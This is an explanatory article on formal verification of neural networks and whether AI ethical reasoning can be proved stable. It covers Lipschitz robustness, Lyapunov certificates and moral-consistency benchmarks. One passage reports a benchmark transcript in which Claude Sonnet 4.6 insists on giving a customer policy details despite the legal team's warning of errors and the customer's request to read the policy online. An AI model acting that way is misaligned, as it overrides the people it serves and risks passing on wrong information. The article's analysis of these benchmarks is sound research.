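# Formal guarantees of stable ethical reasoning in learned AI systems

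## What it means to prove something about a neural network

In computer science, formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long used it on aircraft controllers, medical devices and other software whose failure could cause serious harm. Over the past decade or so, researchers have extended it to neural networks, the learned programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, and some now want to extend it to ethics. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), for instance, sets out a desired theorem of "ethical consistency", by which a small change in a system's situation would cause only a proportionate change in how it ranks its ethical principles. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose writing selected moral values as properties that a machine can check.

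To prove that an AI's ethical reasoning is stable, one needs a definite system, a definite range of situations, a requirement exact enough to settle whether any given behaviour meets it, and an argument that covers every situation in that range. All of these are harder to supply for a language model than for an aircraft controller, and the difficulty starts with what a language model is.

### A network is a function, and a language model runs it in a loop

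A neural network is a function computed by layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A common nonlinear step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterward, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) writes the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a list of constants. The numbers the network computes on the way from input to output are its activations, which vary with the input.

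A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The network outputs a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program around the network picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

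The program usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks *all* 44% of the time. Before applying the softmax, it divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, and a lower temperature makes the pick less random. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of *all* rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At zero, by convention, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Prompts, including the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's text, change the activations but not the weights. The same loop produces the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, one token at a time.

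Random sampling limits which guarantees about a language model can be true. In exact arithmetic, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain random sampling the model has some chance of writing any sentence its vocabulary can spell, including harmful ones. A guarantee that it will *never* write a certain sentence is therefore false. A true guarantee has to be about something else, such as the sentence's probability, the text produced by always choosing the most likely token, or a larger system with a filter that blocks the sentence.

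### The form of a guarantee

Most formal guarantees about neural networks have the form "for every input x in the set X, property P holds of f(x)." *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) writes this as ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)), where ψ is the property. The guarantee has four parts: the system f, the covered inputs X, the property P and the proof. X and P together make up the specification. Some researchers, including Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, split the specification into preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output, but the content is the same.

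ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, illustrates what a specification looks like. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes it as a network that models an aircraft controller. The network takes five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion and returns one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing in. Here X is a range of values for each of the five measurements, and P is a condition on the network's output. Both are plain arithmetic, so a computer can work with them directly.

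A made-up network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on X. Let x measure how hard a user presses a chatbot for somebody's private address, and let the chatbot keep the address private as long as f(x) is zero or more, where

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

At pressures of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the output is 1, 2, 1, 0 and −1. It is easy to prove that the address stays private for every pressure from 0 to 2, because the output climbs in a straight line from 1 to 2 and comes back down to 1. The same claim about every pressure from 0 to 4 is false, even though the network and the property are the same. A company that had proved the first claim could still advertise a chatbot that "provably protects privacy" without mentioning that the proof covers only pressures up to 2.

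Changing the property changes the guarantee just as much. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu discuss a network that sorts drivers' reaction times into slow, medium and fast. Local robustness, the property that verification researchers study most, requires every input within a distance δ of a given input to receive the same label. A weaker property requires only that no input within that distance of one labelled fast be labelled slow, though it may be labelled medium. This weaker property may be the one that matters for a car deciding whether to hand control back to its driver. One could also let a single measurement vary and hold the rest fixed, which covers far fewer inputs.

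### Verifiers, counterexamples and certificates

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find an input that violates it. It usually looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which P fails. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time or precision and return "unknown".

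A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can settle every question given enough time. A guarantee requires soundness but not completeness. A program that returned "proved" for every property would settle every question, but its results would be worthless. A sound program that often returns "unknown" is frustrating to use, but any proof it does report is valid.

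The privacy network shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove something true. For pressures from 0 to 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only these ranges can conclude that the output lies between −1 and 3. This is correct but doesn't rule out a negative output, so the verifier returns "unknown", even though the real output never falls below 1. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 1 and bounds each half separately, the output ranges become 1 to 2 and 0 to 3, which proves that the output is never negative. Complete verifiers depend on repeated splitting, and the computation this requires can grow exponentially.

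Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking that no counterexample exists is harder, because the claim depends on a long search by complicated software that may have bugs. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, such as a proof file, that a much simpler program can check without repeating the search. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users then have to trust the checker instead, which can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. A buyer who hears that a product's ethics are provably stable could reasonably start by asking for the certificate and the specification it certifies.

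### Tests, statistical bounds and proofs

The evidence that developers offer about AI systems usually comes from tests rather than proofs. Testing establishes only that the system passed on the inputs somebody tried. Accuracy scores summarize tests, and Dolcetti and colleagues note that they give no formal guarantee. Testers cannot try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

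A statistical bound goes further. It is a limit on how often something happens, inferred from samples and true with a stated confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. At the customary 95% confidence, however, that record supports only a bound of about three failures per million miles, assuming failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The bound also assumes that road conditions stay the same, so it may no longer hold if people drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

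A proof rules out failure on every input it covers, including inputs nobody thought to test. This advantage over testing matters most when someone is looking for a failure. Suppose that one user in ten thousand applies more than level 3 pressure to the privacy chatbot. A random sample of a thousand conversations will contain no failure about nine times in ten, and a statistician could honestly report that leaks are rare. An attacker who wants the address will go straight to level 4. Drechsler and Plump similarly distinguish a training objective, which can strongly discourage a behaviour but still leave it some probability, from a formal invariant, a condition that the modelled system must never violate.

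A proof can also be about probabilities. A verifier could in principle prove from the weights, without sampling, that for every prompt in X, the probability of a given token stays below one in a thousand. That result would have the same logical standing as the statement about aircraft advice. A statistical bound, by contrast, depends on how the samples were drawn and has a stated chance of being wrong.

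### From the mathematical model to the running system

A running AI system is a physical object, so a proof can only be about a mathematical model of it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, notes that the guarantees are only as good as the model. A claim about the running system is therefore incomplete, even if the proof is correct, unless it states every assumption that links the model to the world.

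Some of these assumptions concern arithmetic. Verifiers often treat a network as if it computed with real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 returns 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. On a busy server, the order depends on how many users' requests the machine is handling together, which is the main reason a hosted language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which verifiers prove things about, from the deployed network that people use. The standard language for writing specifications has begun to reflect this difference, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and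 colleagues, 2026) requires each specification to declare which kind of number the network uses.

Other assumptions concern meaning, and these are more troublesome for ethics. Drechsler and Plump's reasoning program compares possible actions using marks such as "endangers human life" or "violates autonomy", each of them true or false. Something else has to set these marks based on the actual conversation. If it mislabels manipulation as honest persuasion, the program will reach a formally correct but ethically wrong decision, and the proof will not reveal the error. The privacy network has the same weakness, because its guarantee is about the number x, and somebody has to turn a pleading, flattering or threatening message into that number.

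A guarantee about outcomes, such as that nobody comes to harm, requires still more. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving it relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. They also show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, although those beliefs may still be false.

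The claim that an AI's ethical reasoning is provably stable therefore has to mean roughly that specific weights, run with a specific arithmetic and method of picking tokens, satisfy a property P for every conversation in a set X. The claim also assumes that X and P capture the conversations and conduct people care about. P has to specify what "stable" means, since the word has more than one meaning.

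## What "stable ethical reasoning" could mean

Something is stable if one quantity stays fixed while another changes. Claims about stable ethics in AI differ in what stays fixed and what changes. Let v(x; θ) be the verdict, such as "permissible" or "wrong", that a network with weights θ gives on a description x when the program always picks the most likely token. A company could then mean at least four things by stability.

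### Four senses of stability

Stability across inputs means that morally equivalent descriptions get the same verdict:

v(x; θ) = v(x′; θ) for all x and x′ in X with x ~ x′.

Here x ~ x′ means that the two descriptions differ only in ways that don't matter morally. The verdict must be the same for both. If the program samples its tokens at random, the probability of each verdict must be the same instead, perhaps within a small tolerance.

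Stability over time concerns a long conversation or a long stretch of written reasoning. Let q be a question and h the text that comes before it. The requirement is

v(hq; θ) = v(q; θ) for every h of up to T tokens that has no bearing on q.

The verdict on q must stay fixed as the text before it grows. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, this is formally a case of stability across inputs. It deserves a separate name because small shifts can add up. If each turn can move the probability of a verdict by one percentage point, fifty turns can move it by fifty points. The model's own replies are also part of the text it processes next. Engineers often prove that a process settles by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step.

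Stability under retraining means that new weights keep the old disposition. If U(θ) is the set of weights that a given training procedure could produce from θ, the requirement is

v(x; θ′) = v(x; θ) for every x in X and every θ′ in U(θ).

The whole mapping from descriptions to verdicts must stay fixed on X while the weights change. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* proposes a weaker theorem for systems that learn from experience, in which the probability that the system repeats a decision D in circumstances C approaches 1 as learning continues. *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks* (Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, 2018) also uses "stability" to mean convergence, in this case of learned models to a common function. Verdicts can change a great deal before they converge, and the proposed theorem doesn't restrict which decision the system settles on.

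Stability under self-modification concerns a system that writes or trains its own successor. Write S → S′ when S can produce S′. For some property P, such as giving the right verdicts on a certain list of cases, the requirement is

if P(S) and S → S′, then P(S′).

Together with a proof of P for the first system, this proves P for every later generation by induction. P must stay fixed, since a successor may have a different architecture and share no weights with its predecessor. A proof also has to cover the system's choices, because here the system chooses the change, whereas people choose it in ordinary retraining.

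### Closeness as a substitute for moral equivalence

A verifier needs arithmetic, and the relation ~ isn't arithmetic. Researchers therefore usually replace "morally equivalent" with "close together". The simplest result is local robustness, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write for a classifier f and an input x as

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is some measure of distance. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast the output can change:

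D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where D measures the distance between outputs and L is the Lipschitz constant. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, also defines "standard robustness", which requires only that outputs stay within δ of each other when inputs are within ε. The Lipschitz condition is stronger, as *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) points out. Standard robustness would permit a jump of nearly δ after the tiniest change in the input.

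Once a classifier's Lipschitz constant L is known, proving local robustness takes little further calculation. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, and L limits how quickly the scores can change. Suppose L is 2 under ordinary straight-line distance, and the top score leads the runner-up by 2. The formula that Brau and colleagues give then guarantees the same verdict for every input within 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, of the original. The Lipschitz condition applies to the scores because the verdict jumps at the boundary between two classes, so it cannot satisfy the condition unless it is the same everywhere.

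The "ethical consistency" theorem in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* is a Lipschitz condition on a system's priorities. If P(E|C) is the distribution over ethical principles in circumstances C, the theorem requires some constant L such that

‖P(E|C₁) − P(E|C₂)‖ ≤ L · d(C₁, C₂).

For text, this condition may rule nothing out. Suppose d counts the words that differ between two prompts, and the left side is measured by total variation distance, one of the paper's suggestions, which never exceeds 1. Any two different prompts differ by at least one word, so every language model satisfies the condition with L = 1. A smaller constant, such as L = 0.01, does rule something out, but then changing one word could shift the priorities by at most one percentage point, and some words should shift them much more.

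"Not" is one of those words. Consider three descriptions:

A. The patient has agreed to the operation, and the surgeon is about to start.

B. The patient has not agreed to the operation, and the surgeon is about to start.

C. A man told his doctor that she could operate on him. She begins in a minute.

A and B differ by a single word, but the surgeon may go ahead only in A. C shares no words with A but deserves the same verdict. No value of ε makes local robustness at A fit all three cases. If ε is one word or more, the property covers B, whether or not it also covers C, and a model that satisfies it must treat consent and refusal alike. If ε is smaller, the property covers only A.

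Ages cause the same problem. If a 19-year-old asks a chatbot for a cocktail recipe, deleting the first digit of the stated age makes it 9 and should change the answer, while changing an age from 41 to 42 should not. Some rules also need a sharp threshold. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age if likeness is defined as distance.

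Measuring distance between activations could help, since a well-trained network may place A near C and far from B, but one would have to show this first. If a network barely responds to "not", its activations for A and B will be close together, and a robustness proof will certify the mistake. Learned distances can also be coarse. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked language models to list the morally relevant features of short dilemmas, and compared the lists using a network that turns text into numbers. Lists for unrelated dilemmas still had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, where the maximum is 1.

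### Stable models that nobody should want

A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly stable across inputs and over time. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, and it is robust at every input for every ε.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness ran into this problem years ago. In 2012 Dwork and colleagues defined fairness by a Lipschitz condition, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each outcome. Fleisher's counterexample is a college admissions system that rejects everyone. It treats similar applicants similarly, but those who would have done well can rightly complain. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that Dwork and colleagues already knew that constant predictors pass, and shows that subtler manipulations pass too. The condition limits how much two people's scores can differ, but not who scores higher. If two job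 applicants score 0.6 and 0.5, someone can reverse the scores between these values without violating the condition, because no two scores move further apart.

Bad values can be as stable as good ones. A model that helps every swindler, however they word the request, meets the definition. Brau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own certificates. If a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong at nearby inputs.

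Stability can rise while judgement gets worse. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterward. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of their problems somewhat more often.

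Sometimes a model ought to change its verdict. Suppose a user pastes in a friend's letters and asks whether it is all right to publish them, since the friend has agreed. The chatbot says yes. The user then points out that one letter describes the illness of the friend's sister, whom nobody has asked. All of this was in the first message, so the facts are the same, but the chatbot should now say no. If the definition of stability over time lets only new facts change a verdict, it counts this change as a failure. If it lets arguments change a verdict too, it has to separate good arguments from flattery and nagging. The definition could instead require the model's standard for assessing arguments to stay fixed, and let the verdicts follow from that standard. That seems a more sensible aim, but somebody would have to write the standard down precisely enough for a verifier to use. Stability under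 retraining has a similar drawback, because a guarantee that training cannot change a model's values also prevents training from correcting mistakes in them.

### Deciding which changes should matter

A useful definition therefore requires verdicts to stay the same under morally irrelevant changes and to respond to relevant ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) builds both requirements into a score. It places AI agents in dilemmas with one possible action, such as recommending a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and presents each dilemma in five wordings at five levels of stakes. It calculates four numbers from how often the agent acts, three of which are stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. Stability S falls when different wordings produce different rates of action. Monotonicity M is the net change in the rate from the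 lowest stakes to the highest, divided by the total movement between them, with a correction for noise. Ignoring that correction, rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give an M of 1, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 give zero. Decisiveness D falls as the rates approach 0.5.

The fourth number, P, comes from extra versions of each dilemma in which everyone affected wants the same choice and every authority permits it. If the agent makes that choice in a share c of the runs, then P = 2c − 1. The overall score is the fourth root of S·M·D·P, with a negative P counted as zero. An agent that never acts scores zero overall, as it should. It gets 1 for S, M and D, but the agreed choice is to act in half of the extra versions and not to act in the other half, so c is 0.5 and P is zero.

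A model can also hold a preference too firmly. In a scenario about a financial service's data policies, transcripts show Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisting on giving a customer specific details after the legal team had warned of errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the score might make them rigid. The score is designed so that models with stable but opposite values can both do well. In the original version of that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details in nearly every run and Kimi K2.6 withheld them in 85–90% of runs, and their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.80.

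They present P as the framework's only normative commitment. This seems to understate the framework's commitments, because their wordings must preserve every morally relevant feature, and somebody has to decide which features those are. That decision is easy for changes in punctuation but harder for changes in content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used edited versions of 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Every edit was meant to leave the moral conflict unchanged, and two reviewers agreed that this was true of all 100 edited dilemmas they checked. Yet one kind of edit adds a remark about the other person, such as "They've done this kind of thing before". A record of the same behaviour is arguably evidence about who is to blame, so a model that changes its verdict after this edit may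 be right.

Moral theories also disagree about which differences between cases are morally relevant. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) discusses the trolley problems, in which slight differences in presentation greatly change how people see the case. In one version, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. In another, stopping the trolley requires pushing someone into its path. If only the number of lives matters, these cases are equivalent, and a model that treats them differently is unstable. But if it is worse to use a person as a means, a model that treats them alike has missed a relevant difference. Mathematics cannot settle this disagreement. People's reactions are not a neutral standard either, since according to research cited in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), even the smell of cinnamon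 rolls can affect them.

Whoever defines ~ therefore takes an ethical position. Fleisher reaches the same conclusion about fairness, because deciding which features make two applicants similar already requires a judgement about what is fair. A developer can keep that position modest by defining ~ to cover only changes that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, such as typing errors or the order of the options. A proof of stability under those changes would be useful, but it would cover much less than the phrase "stable ethics" suggests.

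### Verdicts and reasons

The four definitions above concern verdicts, but companies and researchers also make claims about reasoning. Two systems can agree on every case for different reasons. For example, one hospital system might approve an operation when the patient has consented, and another when the file contains a signed form. If the patients who signed in X are exactly those who consented, the two systems give the same verdicts throughout X, so any proof about verdicts on X holds for both systems or for neither. Outside X, if someone forges the signature of a patient who has not consented, only the second system approves the operation.

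Stability of reasons needs its own definition. Let r(x; θ) be the set of features of x on which the verdict depends. Reasons are stable if r(x; θ) = r(x′; θ) whenever x ~ x′, so they stay fixed when the wording varies. A model could meet this requirement and still give unstable verdicts if it weighs the same features differently each time. It could also reach a stable verdict for unstable reasons, for example by refusing one wording of a request because of honesty and another because of loyalty. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) assesses both the verdicts models reach and how they identify and weigh morally relevant features.

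The 2026 benchmark from Kilov and colleagues tests whether a model lists the same features of a dilemma when distractions are added, such as an unrelated story or chat history. They gave eight models 1,000 dilemmas with and without these distractions. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar, with average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86. Kilov and colleagues caution that a model could score perfectly by producing the same generic list for every dilemma. Its lists would be stable in the same way as the answers of a model that always refuses.

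These lists are also written reasoning, and the features a model writes down may differ from the ones that determine its verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. A developer who claims a model's reasoning is stable therefore has to explain how to find r, because neither the verdicts nor the model's explanations are enough to reveal it.

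## What a proof of stability contains, and where published claims fall short

Engineers have proved that some learned systems are stable, mostly small neural networks that control physical machines, such as a drone that has to return to a steady hover after a gust of wind. The proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The same method gives a clear standard for judging claims about stable ethics.

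### Lyapunov's conditions

A proof of this kind has six ingredients:

- a state, meaning the numbers that describe the system at one moment (for the drone, its position, tilt and speeds);
- known dynamics, meaning a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the controller's command;
- a target state where the system should settle;
- a region of starting states;
- a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state;
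- a check that V behaves as required throughout the region.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, write the next state as f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state and π is the controller, and they place the target at zero. V must be continuous and satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

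V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. It behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, where friction reduces the energy until the marble rests at the bottom. If such a V exists, a system that starts near the target stays near it and eventually settles there.

The conditions often hold only in a limited region. Engineers then look for a level c such that all states with V(x) < c lie inside that region. Since V never rises, a system that starts below level c cannot leave the region.

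### A controller with a small error

Suppose the state is a single number x and the next state is x + u(x), where u is a neural network trained to imitate −0.5x. Exact imitation would halve x at every step. A verifier has proved that u(x) is within 0.05 of −0.5x for every x from −1 to 1.

The next state is then 0.5x + e, where the error e lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If V(x) = |x|, then after one step V is at most 0.5|x| + 0.05, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is greater than 0.1. A system that starts at 1 will be within 0.55 of the target after one step, 0.325 after two and 0.101 after ten. The proof guarantees that the system approaches the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, but it doesn't establish where the system goes inside that interval.

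No choice of V can prove convergence to zero from this error limit alone, because some networks within the limit do not converge to zero. If the error is always 0.05, the system settles at 0.1. Another network within the limit could make the state alternate between 1/30 and −1/30 forever. Proving convergence to zero requires a stronger bound on the error, for example that it never exceeds 0.1|x|. Each step then leaves at most 0.6|x|, so the state converges to zero.

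### What engineers have checked so far

The networks in such proofs are tiny compared with language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes two relevant sets of problems from a yearly contest between verifiers. The first, lsnc_relu, has 6 input dimensions and 275 parameters and concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. For each problem, a verifier must determine whether Lyapunov's conditions hold in a ring of states where V lies between two given values. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the real equations would require a bound on the approximation error, as in the example above.

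The second set, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with 2 to 6 state dimensions and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Its certificates concern safety rather than settling. The verifier must show that every state certified as safe respects the task's constraints, and that the system never moves from a certified state to an uncertified one. These problems cover the whole bounded state space, whereas most robustness problems cover a small neighbourhood of one input.

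Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good results, often produces a value function, an estimate of long-term cost. This function seems a natural choice for V, but it may rise at some steps. Long and colleagues therefore add a learned correction to it and relax the second condition so that V may rise temporarily, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next M steps is below its current value. The weights must average at least 1, because smaller weights could bring the weighted average below the current value even if V had risen.

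Long and colleagues illustrate the benefit of looking more than one step ahead with a system whose state doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the controller cares about future costs. The controlled system is stable whenever γ is above 1/3, but a standard method with the one-step condition proves this only for γ above 0.809. Looking two steps ahead lowers that limit to 0.623. Failing to find a certificate therefore does not show that a system is unstable. Long and colleagues also report certificates for controllers trained on two standard collections of simulated tasks, Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, but describe that evidence as empirical. They obtain formally verifiable regions by training a controller and its function V together.

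Some proofs do not even require known dynamics. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, observe a system at sampled states, train V on the samples and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. The conditions hold everywhere if they hold at every sample with a margin of at least Lε, where every state lies within ε of a sample and the quantity in the conditions changes by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.01, covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes 1,000 samples, and covering six such dimensions with a grid takes 10^18. Basu and colleagues try the method on a system with one state variable and on an electric motor. They enforce V's Lipschitz constant during training, but they have to assume one for the unknown system, and suggest estimating it. If the estimate is too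 low, the guarantee fails.

Their proof also does not require a target. It shows that two runs of the system given the same inputs draw closer together, wherever they end up. This could suit ethics, because nobody would have to write down the right verdict in advance, but both runs might end in a bad one.

### Assuming a Lipschitz constant

For a language model, the state could be the text so far. Developers know the model's dynamics better than a drone's because they have the weights and the code that picks tokens, but a proof must allow for whatever the user types. The target and V are harder to supply because the text only gets longer and never settles. A proof would need some quantity computed from the text, such as the probability of a verdict, and a V that falls as this quantity approaches its intended value.

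The "ethical consistency" theorem in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* compares a system's priorities in two similar circumstances. It includes no dynamics, so it concerns continuity, which doesn't ensure that a system settles over time. For example, a function that doubles every difference satisfies a Lipschitz condition with L = 2. If a program applies the function ten times, each time to the previous output, a difference of 0.01 grows to 10.24. Repetition is guaranteed to shrink differences only if L is below 1.

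More seriously, the theorem is circular. To support its claim of proportionate change, the paper proposes that a Lipschitz condition "can be applied" to the priorities, but that condition is the same claim written as an inequality. A proof would have to derive a value for the Lipschitz constant L from something else, such as the weights of a particular network. The paper gives no such derivation and no trained network that satisfies the condition.

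The paper places the theorem under the heading "Theoretical Foundations and Desired Theorems" and describes it as a sample. The theorem is useful as a list of things to prove, because it separates consistency from robustness, convergence and agreement with human judgement. One of the paper's suggestions for achieving convergence is to reduce the learning rate over time, so that each update changes the system less. This needs care, because if the updates shrink quickly enough, the system will settle regardless of what it has been learning. For example, if every update is at most half the size of the one before, all the updates together can move the system at most twice as far as the first update did.

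### How large the constant can get

One can calculate a Lipschitz constant for a real network, but the simplest method, multiplying the layers' bounds together, gives enormous numbers. If each of 32 layers multiplies differences by at most 10, the bound for the network is 10^32. If the top verdict's score leads the runner-up's by 2, the robustness formula from Brau and colleagues guarantees the same verdict within a distance of about 1.4 × 10^−32. A computer that stores numbers to 16 significant digits cannot represent such a small change to a number near 1, so in practice the guarantee covers only the original input.

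The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' bounds, because layers don't all stretch differences in the same direction. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their bounds is 100, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The matrix inequality that Basu and colleagues use to limit V's constant accounts for such interactions. But its matrix has roughly one row for every neuron, so a method that is manageable for a motor's Lyapunov function would be very hard to apply to a language model.

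Developers can also limit each layer's Lipschitz constant during training. Most language models add a layer's output to its input, so if the added part has a constant of 0.1, the layer multiplies differences between inputs by at most 1.1. Over 32 such layers the bound is about 21, which would be small enough to use, but ordinary training doesn't enforce the limit on each layer.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. The network takes the dot product of each token's vector with the others, turns these products into weights with the softmax, and gives each token a weighted average of the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

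A simplified version, with single numbers in place of vectors, shows why. Give three tokens the values q, a and −a. The first token's new value is

(q·e^(q²) + a·e^(qa) − a·e^(−qa)) / (e^(q²) + e^(qa) + e^(−qa)).

When q is 0, the three weights are equal and the new value is 0. If q then moves slightly, the new value moves (1 + 2a²)/3 times as far. This factor is 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100, so no single L works for every a.

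Limiting the size of *a* makes the constant finite again. Most language models do this by normalizing vectors before attention, which means dividing each one by a measure of its size. But normalization also magnifies differences between very small vectors. Designers commonly add 10^−5 under a square root in the formula to avoid dividing by zero, and differences can then be magnified by a factor of up to about 316. A finite constant therefore usually exists for a deployed language model, but it is difficult to prove one small enough to be useful.

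### Reasoning steps that converge

*S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026) supplies more of what Lyapunov's method requires, though it concerns reasoning in general rather than ethics. It describes a system that revises its answer in cycles and whose state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Two more numbers, which Slaoui calls hormones, track how far the reasoning has settled and how much uncertainty remains. The system stops when its state has almost stopped changing, the first hormone is high, and the second is low.

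Slaoui proves that the two hormones settle at a unique point, using half the squared distance from that point as the Lyapunov function V. The proof assumes that the rest of the system stays fixed, that there are no delays or random disturbances, and that each hormone damps its own changes more strongly than the two disturb each other. The default settings meet this last condition, with damping of at least 0.551 for one hormone and 0.776 for the other, and disturbance of at most 0.475. This is a genuine Lyapunov proof for a system of two variables, but, as Slaoui acknowledges, it does not show that the reasoning itself converges.

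A second theorem does conclude that the reasoning converges, but it assumes that each reasoning step is a contraction, meaning that with the hormones fixed, a step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some L_s below 1. With fixed hormones, convergence would follow from a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. Slaoui adds a proof that the reasoning still converges when the state and the hormones affect each other, if this feedback is weak enough. The strength of the state's influence on the hormones, multiplied by the strength of the hormones' influence on the state, must be less than (1 − L_s)(1 − L_h), where L_h is the hormones' own contraction factor. In a simulation modelled on Sudoku, L_s is 0.6 and L_h is 0.489, so the product must be below about 0.204. The product is zero because the simulated hormones have no influence on the state. Slaoui notes that the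 case with influence in both directions remains untested.

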